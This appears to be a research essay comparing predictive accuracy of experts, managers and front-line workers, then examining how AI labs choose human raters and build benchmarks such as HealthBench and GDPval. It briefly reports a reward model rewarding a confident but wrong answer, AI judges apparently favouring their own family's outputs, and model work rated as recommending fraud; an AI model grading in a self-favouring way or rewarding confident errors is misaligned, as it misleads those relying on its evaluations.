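These studies compare people who have expertise with people who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. In *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) try to address this with a randomized trial due to run until mid-March 2026. It compares reviewers who have published on a project's exact topic with reviewers from the same field who know the topic less well. The comparison matters in practice because funding agencies usually prefer the reviewer whose work is closest to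 the proposal.

### Harder predictions

Expertise might matter more when a question is hard. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 13 senior scientists and 60 doctoral students to predict patterns in a large set of academic papers. They had to say which features of a paper, such as the share of female authors, best predict whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. In the harder version, they had to say which of 78 possible pairs of features matter in combination. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.

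On the easier questions, senior scientists did about as well as students, and people who had published on inequality did about as well as those who hadn't. On the harder questions about gender, those who had published on the topic scored 0.118 and the others −0.042, a significant difference (P = .038). On the harder questions about race, senior scientists scored 0.205 and students 0.111, but there were so few senior scientists that the gap could easily be due to chance (P = .35).

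The one significant result is weak evidence because it was one of eight comparisons, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. Li and colleagues themselves say that an isolated finding can't support a general conclusion about expertise.

Their study also shows that a grader can reward qualities that don't make a theory more accurate. A language model graded the written theories without knowing who had produced them, and gave significantly higher marks to those by senior scientists and by people who had published on the topic. It also gave higher marks to longer theories with more causal steps, although these did not predict the data any better. Two senior academics who graded a sample of the theories broadly agreed with the model's marks, so human graders probably favor elaborate theories too.

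Averaging helped here too. On the easier questions about race, the average human scored 0.411, while the combined human forecast scored 0.584. But on one of the harder gender questions, every person and AI system that picked a particular pair of features got the direction of its effect wrong, so averaging their answers could not have corrected the error.

### People who work on the problem directly

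Most of these studies compare academics with one another or with lay people, and leave out those who deal with a problem every day. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* includes them, with 14,076 forecasts from academics, practitioners and members of the public about ways to reduce partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices and political violence. An experiment with 32,059 people then measured 75 predicted effects.

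Academics and practitioners both predicted results more accurately than the public. Academics were better at recognising which effects would not appear, while practitioners were better at recognising which ones would. The practitioners may have known more about what works, or they may have predicted success more often. Their forecasts would probably be more useful for choosing which ideas deserve a cheap first trial, because a good idea that never gets a trial is lost. The academics' forecasts would probably be more useful for deciding whether to pay for a national programme.

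## Engineers, managers and front-line staff predicting results at work

People who work with a product or a customer every day usually report to managers who don't. When the two disagree about what will happen, the person with more status is therefore usually further from the work. The best-known disagreement of this kind was about the Space Shuttle.

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every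 day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

### How each side estimated the risk

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, produced the best-documented of the pessimistic estimates by reviewing nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or roughly 1 in 25. Some of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. Special care with parts and inspections might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubles the risk per flight.

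NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle carried a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. They also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities, but this doesn't explain why their figure was so far from the engineers'.

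The managers could point to 24 shuttle flights that had all come home safely. But if the true risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so this record barely helped show which estimate was right. The condition of the returning hardware was more informative. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, which engineers had designed not to erode at all. The failure of one of these seals later destroyed Challenger. Officials had noted that the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no margin of safety, even if it is still standing.

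NASA's standards for the main engines had slipped in a similar way. The original rule let an engine run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. Later, inspectors found cracks in a set of turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set the limit for such blades at 1,375 seconds, with no margin, although about two thirds of the blade sets tested for longer had cracked.

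Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have believed the figure, in which case they and their engineers were hardly communicating. If they were exaggerating, the figure wasn't really a prediction, so we can learn little from it about how well managers can predict.

### What the later flights show

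NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 than to the managers' 1 in 100,000. But Challenger should not count as a test of the estimates, because its loss is the reason people remember them. The 110 flights after it are a fairer test. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights is about 67% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it is 1 in 100,000. Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003, and that loss multiplies the odds in favour of the engineers' figure by about 600.

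Columbia was lost because foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its wing. Feynman's appendix covered the boosters, the main engines and the computer systems, but not this danger. So the engineers' figure was about right for the total risk, but this doesn't show that they had correctly identified its sources.

Engineers' estimates for the main engines alone differed by a factor of at least 100. Feynman reasoned that the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds would mean one in 500 engine runs. He therefore wouldn't put the risk of the engines causing a mission to fail below 1 in 500. The last column below gives the chance, under each estimate, of 135 flights without such a failure.

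| Source of the estimate | Risk per mission | Chance of 135 flights without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Feynman's minimum | 1 in 500 | 76% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

No main engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle. That record fits the most optimistic estimates best, but it doesn't rule out the others, and NASA kept improving the engines. Engineers close to the hardware disagreed about the risk. Rocketdyne's engineers built the engines and presumably knew them better than anyone, but they also worked for the company that sold them. Their estimate was 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers' and only ten times higher than management's.

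The shuttle is also a single case that became famous because the pessimists were right. An engineer's warning that a bridge will fall rarely gets written up if the bridge stays standing. To know how far to trust engineers' warnings, one would need a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcomes.

### The iceberg of ignorance

Management writers often cite figures that seem to fill this gap. According to the "iceberg of ignorance", front-line employees know of 100% of an organisation's problems, supervisors 74%, middle managers 9% and top managers 4%. A Lean Journey, a management blog, traces the idea to a study that the Japanese consultant Sidney Yoshida presented at the International Quality Symposium in Mexico City in 1989.

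A search for Yoshida's study found only retellings, with no account of how he counted problems or whom he asked. The retellings also disagree on the numbers. Advisorpedia's *Why Leaders Miss What Employees Know* places the research at a Japanese car manufacturer and repeats the usual figures, while Qualee's *Melting the Iceberg of Ignorance* gives almost 90% for front-line employees and around 60% for middle managers. The original study may exist, but until someone finds it, the figures can't be treated as evidence.

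Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* quotes the claim as being about "front line problems" and warns against the naive reading that line workers know everything. Front-line employees together know all the front-line problems almost by definition, but no single employee does. Front-line problems also exclude some that executives are likely to see first, such as a loan the company can't repay. Knowing that a problem exists is different from predicting what it will lead to.

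### Hotel staff and their executives

Carina Hallin and two different groups of colleagues have each compared predictions by hotel staff of different ranks. They checked the predictions against results, but neither study involves technical failures, so the studies can't confirm the shuttle case.

Hallin, Øgaard and Marnburg (2009), in *Exploring Qualitative Differences in Knowledge Sources*, had 39 executives and 38 front-line employees from 12 hotels predict uncertain outcomes for their business and industry. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Executives tended to be overconfident and front-line employees underconfident, but those differences weren't significant either. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation, so either group could still be modestly more accurate. By contrast, *The anchoring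 heuristic and overconfidence bias among frontline employees* (2020) reports considerable overconfidence among front-line workers at a British freight company.

The study that people cite as evidence that front-line staff predict better came later. In *A Prediction Contest*, Hallin, Andersen and Tveterås (2012) surveyed employees and executives every month at one hotel in Norway and one in Denmark. They collected 347 completed surveys from front-line employees and 84 from executives and other managers.

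Respondents answered 13 questions about how the next 12 months would compare with the present, such as whether teamwork would improve and whether the hotel would become more competitive. They weren't asked to predict revenue. The researchers combined each group's answers into an index and tested whether changes in the index predicted changes in the hotel's revenue per available room, relative to other hotels in the area.

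Changes in the employees' index predicted relative revenue two months later (P = .002). The relationship was in the same direction for the executives' index but missed the usual threshold for significance (P = .073). Hallin and colleagues conclude that front-line employees predict better than executives.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a P value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the relationship. The analysis used 28 monthly observations for employees but only 13 for executives, whose survey started later. The P values and sample sizes imply that both indexes had a partial correlation of about 0.59 with revenue two months later (the correlation that remains after allowing for the answers in more recent months), so the two groups seem to have predicted revenue about equally well. The executives' model explained more of the variation in revenue, 51% against 36%,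 but a model with three predictors can fit 13 observations quite well by luck.

The employees' index predicted some of the errors in the hotels' own financial forecasts (P = .028). The executives' index did not (P = .22), but the difference in sample size could also explain that. Front-line staff probably knew something the forecasts had left out, but the executives may have known it too.

It is harder to say what the staff knew. Their answers about how guests would talk about the hotel had no detectable relationship with later revenue, though you would expect people who meet guests all day to judge this best. The best single predictor was whether employees thought their own chances of promotion would improve. Answers about how well managers would solve problems and whether the hotel would develop new services also predicted revenue. Perhaps employees can tell from inside whether a business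 is well run. But with 13 questions, each tested at three points in time, a couple of significant results would appear by chance.

The employees' index predicted revenue better at one hotel than at the other. At the hotel where it did better, front-line respondents had worked in the industry for an average of 13 years and executives for nine. At the other, front-line respondents averaged six years and executives 12. Two hotels provide only weak evidence, but the difference suggests that the index may have predicted revenue because of the staff's experience rather than their low rank.

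Hotel staff can also affect the result they are predicting. If they expect a bad year, they may work less hard and help bring it about. Hallin and colleagues found that employees' current commitment to their jobs didn't predict later performance, which makes it less likely that staff influenced the results in this way.

### What managers' forecasts leave out

*The Information Asymmetry between Management and Rank-and-File Employees*, a much larger study, tested whether managers already use what their employees know. It used 153,227 predictions from Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers and can say whether they expect the company's performance to get better, stay the same or get worse over the next six months. The researchers coded these answers as +1, 0 and −1 and averaged them for each company.

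They then compared each average with the error in a forecast that management issued within the following 30 days. The employees' outlook predicted these errors, which it could not have done if managers had already taken account of everything their employees knew. Managers had therefore used only part of that information. The unused part was smaller at companies whose top managers were more experienced and more engaged with the company's internal affairs, and larger at decentralised companies and those with weak internal controls.

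Further tests suggested that managers weren't leaving the information out on purpose. At least for ordinary companies, this fits a failure to communicate better than deliberate exaggeration, the two explanations Feynman gave for NASA's figure. The study does not show that employees forecast better than managers. A manager's forecast can be more accurate than the staff's and still improve when it includes what the staff know, just as doctors' predictions in intensive care may improve when they take into account whether a nurse agrees.

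### Employees' decisions about stock options

An employee can tick "get better" on a website without much thought, but loses money by being wrong about a stock option, which is the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An employee who expects the share price to rise usually does better by waiting, while one who expects it to fall does better by exercising the option now, which means buying the shares at the fixed price, and then selling them.

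Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied when over 50,000 employees at seven corporations exercised their stock options. After adjusting for other factors that affect the timing, they found that share returns over the next six months were 10% higher when employees had exercised few options than when they had exercised many. Junior employees' decisions contained at least as much information about future returns as senior employees' did.

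In the largest direct comparison of ranks in a workplace, status gave no advantage. Kahneman and Klein doubted that anyone could learn to predict share prices from public information, but employees also have information that the public lacks. A salesperson may know weeks before investors do that orders have dried up.

The comparison may be unfair to senior employees, however. Executives face stricter rules and more scrutiny when trading their own company's shares, so they may be unable to act on what they know. They may also exercise options simply to diversify their wealth or pay for a house. And because there are more junior employees, one person's need for cash has less effect on their average. The study shows that information reaches people far down the hierarchy, but it can't show that a junior employee, asked directly, would predict the share price as well as the chief executive.

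### Company prediction markets

Some companies have let employees of different ranks bet on results in prediction markets. Employees trade contracts that pay out if, for instance, a product launches on time, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013; final version 2015) compared markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries with experts' forecasts.

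At Ford, employees from marketing, engineering and vehicle design traded in a prediction market on weekly sales of six vehicle lines. An expert issued an official forecast 11 days before each week began, and most traders had no access to it. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the expert's, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. The market covered only 13 weeks, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = .104).

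Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with the markets, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the judgments experts had made when setting up the contracts. Before a market on the number of new Gmail users, for example, Google would ask the Gmail product manager to divide the possible results into five equally likely ranges. The middle of the central range served as the manager's forecast. The markets beat these forecasts too, though Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that the experts may have put less effort into them than Ford's experts did.

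None of this evidence compares one rank with another. Google opened its markets to every employee, and Ford and Koch invited people with relevant expertise. A market price also combines many people's views, and averaging made the scientists' answers in Burgman's workshops more accurate regardless of who was in the group. The markets are evidence for pooling judgments. Someone would have to separate the trades by rank before they could be evidence for junior judgment.

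In Google's prediction markets, people who worked on a project, or had a friend who did, made 10% of the trades about it. They were more likely than others to bet on the project's success, and on average they broke even. Software engineers who worked at headquarters and had been at the company longer did better than other traders and were less optimistic. They knew the company well but usually had no project of their own at stake. The people closest to a project may have been too attached to it, as Christakis suspected of doctors who knew a patient well, or they may have wanted to make it look good.

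The markets could also change the results they were predicting. At one company meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a leader for an important project, and that traders in the market had predicted this. The executive joked about "the lack of brown-nosing at this company" and announced a change of plan, and Google made the hire that quarter. Anyone who had bet on a seventh failure would have lost, even though that bet had been right six times and had helped persuade the company to act.

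Ford's employees were much worse at predicting what customers would like. The company ran markets on whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a target level of interest in focus groups. Prices were far too high for features on which employees were divided. A price of 0.5 should mean an even chance of success, but features priced around that level seem never to have reached the target. Working on cars every day evidently didn't teach them how an ordinary buyer would react.

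### Circus performers judging their own acts and other people's

Predicting the public's reaction is a large part of the job in show business. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, compared the people who create circus acts with the managers who decide which acts to put in a show. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, the participants were 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs. Each watched videos of ten new acts and predicted how much audiences would like them, share them and support them with money. Berg then compared these predictions with the responses of 13,248 audience members.

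Circus creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did. Managers tended to undervalue unconventional acts. Some of these flopped, but others were among the most popular, and creators were better at identifying the popular ones. Creators lost this advantage when judging their own acts, which they were too optimistic about. Software developers similarly struggle to estimate their own speed.

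Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, according to Lee (2016), an article from Stanford's business school, so a lack of stage experience can't easily explain their results. People who did both jobs were more accurate than those who only managed. Berg thinks this is because creators spend their days looking for unusual ideas that might work before they judge them, while managers go straight to judging and rely on what has worked before.

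Berg tested this explanation in a laboratory experiment, randomly assigning some participants to think up new product ideas and others to write criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked four products in the order they expected consumers to prefer. Those who had thought up ideas were more likely to put the best product first. Because the groups were assigned at random, this result can't be explained by creative people having better taste.

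The best of the four products was also highly novel, so anything that made participants fonder of novelty would have made them look more accurate. If the novel product had failed, the inventors might have done worse. The circus study is more reassuring on this point because it included novel acts that failed.

The experiment bears on AI feedback because rubric writers also write down criteria. If the result carries over, people who have just written a rubric for short stories may undervalue a good story that breaks the usual rules. A developer could test this by having some raters attempt the task before grading it, and comparing their grades with readers' reactions. The circus results are also a reason to recruit people who currently do the work, as long as they grade only other people's work.

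Even then, feedback can mislead them. Berg found that the creators' advantage weakened when their own poor ideas had succeeded with audiences. A performer who gets a standing ovation for a weak act receives the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but learns the wrong lesson from it.

### Grant reviewers close to the work they judge

A scientist reviewing grant applications may judge work very close to her own. The economist Danielle Li studied this at the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States, in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). According to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she used records of over 100,000 applications, including their scores, whether they won funding, and how many members of the review committee did related work.

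A reviewer who knows an area well can tell its strong applications from its weak ones, so she should raise the scores of the strong ones and lower the rest, while a reviewer who merely favours her own area should raise them all. With a measure of how good each application really was, researchers can estimate the separate effects of knowledge and favouritism.

A simple comparison would still be misleading, because the best scientists may also have the most colleagues on the committee. The appendix to Li's paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, therefore compares applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent, rather than temporary, committee members. These applicants were of similar quality, so if permanent members have more influence, a difference in the applicants' success is more likely to reflect who was on the committee than how good the work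 was.

Li found that reviewers were both better informed about work in their own area and more biased towards it. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could lower the quality of funded research. The margin depends on how quality is measured, and scientific merit is harder to measure than deaths or weekly car sales.

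Who applies matters too, as well as how accurately reviewers judge. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Li worries that a field run like an old boys' club may put off students from minorities or rural colleges, who then never apply. Comparing reviewers' scores with the quality of applications would miss that loss.

Reviewers can be harsher on work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment in which reviewers didn't know whose work they were judging, and those whose research was closest to it gave the harshest evaluations. They may have seen flaws that others missed or been protecting their own approach.

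A developer who hires specialists to grade answers in their own field therefore can't correct for bias by taking a fixed amount off every score. It would be better to find out which way each specialist is biased, for instance by mixing in answers that favour rival methods and are already known to be right or wrong. A specialist who marks down a correct answer because it uses a competitor's method can still grade other answers in the field well.

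## How AI companies choose their raters

The studies so far measured people's accuracy by comparing their judgments with results, but AI companies have mostly chosen raters in other ways. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic selected freelancers for agreeing with staff or for writing well. By 2026, AI companies were also paying lawyers, doctors and engineers, whom they seem to select largely by career and qualifications.

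### Freelancers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI used the judgments of about 40 freelancers to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. It found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, such as violent or political ones, and ranked several outputs from best to worst. The researchers checked how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for offensive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but it made the final choice subjectively.

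A test like this finds people who judge as the researchers do, which suits the role Coyne calls extension. It doesn't seem to have made the raters more consistent. Those who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3%. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The screening may still have helped with sensitive text, which was its main purpose.

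Nineteen of the freelancers answered a survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Nearly 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, mostly letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

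Most of Anthropic's raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The company kept the raters whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. They selected for writing because it is easier to check than judgment.

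In a later comparison of about 320 pairs of replies, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, each was right about 75% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63). Their accuracy would be lower than that if they shared some mistakes, and some pairs probably had no better reply.

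This kind of rater was a reasonable choice for many tasks. About 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers were for generated text or ideas, such as a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, and an ordinary reader can judge whether a story is fun. These raters were less suited to judging facts. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check much, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

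Anthropic's reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a person asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, while the other confidently explains the process but says there are 270 electors instead of 538. The reward model scored the confident reply much higher. However, researchers had written both replies, and the model had trained only on replies written by other models, so the unfamiliar style may have contributed to the mistake.

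Neither company selected its raters for status or for proximity. A freelancer who preferred one advertisement to another never found out which would have sold more. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text contained violence. That was probably wise, since raters can identify violence in a text without having to guess at its consequences.

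### Lawyers at $400 an hour

Companies now pay far more for raters with professional qualifications. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

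Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists and sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages a little over $130 each, which a lawyer on $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Most contractors must therefore either work short hours or earn much less than the advertised rates for lawyers.

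A search found no published standards for how Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI admit experts. For *Expertise as Proxy* (2026), Ishaan Pota of New York University interviewed "expert" raters on platforms such as Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier. The platforms and their customers define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field. Pota found that the platforms grant the title through an opaque process and revoke it arbitrarily.

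Interviews can't establish how accurate these workers are, and a worker who has lost the title may call the decision arbitrary when the platform had a reason it didn't share. But if platforms were dropping workers for poor accuracy, they could easily give that as the reason.

A degree probably has some value as a first filter, since the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study predicted results better than nonexperts did. But status didn't identify the most accurate academics. So a platform that admits only people with doctorates may get a better pool of raters than one that admits anyone, but it still won't know which of them to trust.

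Reinforcement learning from human feedback works best when reviewers converge on one answer, as they often can in mathematics or engineering. Pota's main argument is that in fields where experts are supposed to disagree, requiring one answer reduces expertise to remembering facts, as in the humanities and social sciences, or creativity to credentials, as in creative fields. Calling the reviewers experts then makes the chosen answer look legitimate without necessarily making the model better.

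This argument seems most convincing for creative work, since literature students get much less practice at developing ideas for an audience than Berg's circus performers do. It is weaker for history or law, where a model that gets the facts wrong is useless however well it debates.

### The physicians behind HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Such a broad pool is useful when customers live all over the world, but these figures don't measure how often the physicians are right.

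*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. Each judgment was a yes or no on whether a response met a criterion, and two physicians usually judged each case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's own paper reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, apparently using a different measure.

The physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but they also said yes 77% of the time, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each said yes to a random 77% of cases would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). The physicians' agreement was therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

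Borgohain and Mariathas also estimated that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in these judgments and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

HealthBench's physicians were therefore about equally strict, but not necessarily equally accurate. Two doctors can each approve 77% of responses but choose different ones, and such differences are part of the 82%. Some of the physicians may be much better judges than others, but it's impossible to tell which from their grades alone.

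Missing context accounted for a small share of the disagreement among physicians. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that they would split were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they split no more often than usual. A doctor or nurse who knows the patient often has the missing context. Physicians also disagreed on 26% of cases about whether to send someone for emergency care, where later events could be strong evidence of the right answer.

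*ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical benchmark, notes that models generated most of HealthBench's conversations. Those conversations involve no real patients, so nobody can check whether the advice helped.

In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the Stanford researcher Nigam Shah called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way" to evaluate models, and it surely tests more than multiple-choice questions do. But *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without formally linking them to medical evidence. A reader therefore can't tell whether an answer graded as correct follows established guidelines or one doctor's habits.

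Developers can fix that problem without following any patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage in a source, so other people can check a physician's claim. Ten models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines but no more than 0.447 on realistic scenarios, where they had to apply the evidence to a patient. The links don't show that patients do better when a model meets the criteria, and the benchmark's makers say their results don't establish clinical effectiveness.

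### Newer health benchmarks

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which comes closer to real practice. Its 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a model. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians adjudicated each task over three rounds of review. OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations.

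OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists the scores out of 100.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
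| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Physicians' answers scored below those of four of the five AI systems on criteria that physicians had approved. The systems may give better answers, but answers also earn points on a rubric for mentioning everything on a list, and a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. Only a comparison of how patients fare under each kind of advice could show which answers are better.

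OpenAI built this benchmark and graded its own products on it, which is a conflict of interest. The choice of AI judge also affects the results. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report that their own system scored 62.7 with OpenAI's judge and 65.9 with a Google model as the judge. That 3.2-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.7-point lead they report over ChatGPT for Clinicians. They warn that benchmarks like this one can't replace studies of patient outcomes.

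Becker's Physician Leadership reports that doctors tested 6,924 conversations in their everyday clinical work before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched. These doctors had a proximity that HealthBench's graders lacked, because they could have seen how their patients fared afterwards. Comparing their ratings with their patients' later health would be more informative than another round of adjudication.

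OpenAI has continued to recruit by professional qualification. In September 2026 it released MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. A licence shows that a therapist has met a legal standard of training, but not whether they can tell from one conversation which people will feel better a month later.

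### The professionals behind GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do paid office work, such as drafting a legal memo or planning a factory layout. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a task takes an experienced person about seven hours on average.

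OpenAI required professionals to have at least four years in the occupation and a résumé showing "professional recognition, promotion, and management responsibilities". They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks, and those it accepted averaged 14 years' experience. Their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Boeing and BBC News.

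The years of experience are some evidence of proximity, but recognition and promotion measure status. Requiring management responsibilities could even count against the people closest to the work, though Berg's circus study suggests that managers who still do the work judge better than those who don't. GDPval doesn't list current practice as a requirement, so someone who left the work years ago could qualify.

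OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for grading. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared finished work without being told which came from a model and which from a person, though they could sometimes guess from the style. Each comparison took more than an hour, and OpenAI collected about 2,000 for each model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original results, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

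Patwardhan and colleagues score agreement between two graders as 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Professional graders averaged 70.8% agreement with each other. An AI judge averaged 65.7% agreement with the professionals, and agreed with them less on the output of OpenAI's more capable models. The judge was a version of GPT-5, and models often rate their own answers more highly.

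OpenAI also took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other professionals how bad it was. In 23% of the ratings, they said GPT-5's work was the better of the two. In about 29%, they said it was bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% where they said it would be catastrophic in real life, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

With these ratings, OpenAI returned to the kind of question it had dropped in 2022 as too speculative. A professional is better placed to answer it than a freelancer, but the answer is still a prediction. The people who wrote the tasks may know how their original work was received, such as whether the client accepted the plan or the court accepted the filing, but GDPval's grades don't use that knowledge.

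Benchmarks of professional work have multiplied since then, and Mercor now has its own, APEX. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover only 208 of 923 occupations. The benchmarks test many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work AI could affect just as much. Mercor found that benchmark makers favour occupations with the largest total wages, so the gap may have more to do with market size than with prestige. Mercor picked the 29 benchmarks itself and sells data that could fill the gaps, so its findings call for some caution.

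These gaps in benchmarks affect who becomes a rater. A court clerk sees every day which filings have to go back for correction, and may judge an AI system's filing better than a famous litigator whose assistants handle the paperwork. If nobody builds a benchmark for clerks' work, companies have little reason to recruit clerks.

### Agreement with and without credentials

Professional raters don't clearly agree with one another more than freelancers do.

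| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's screened freelancers, with one another | 72.6% | About 50% |
| OpenAI's unscreened freelancers, with one another | 77.3% | About 50% |
| Anthropic's researchers, with crowdworkers | About 63% | 50% |
| HealthBench's physicians, with one another | About 78% | About 65% |
| GDPval's professionals, with one another | 70.8% | 50% or slightly more |

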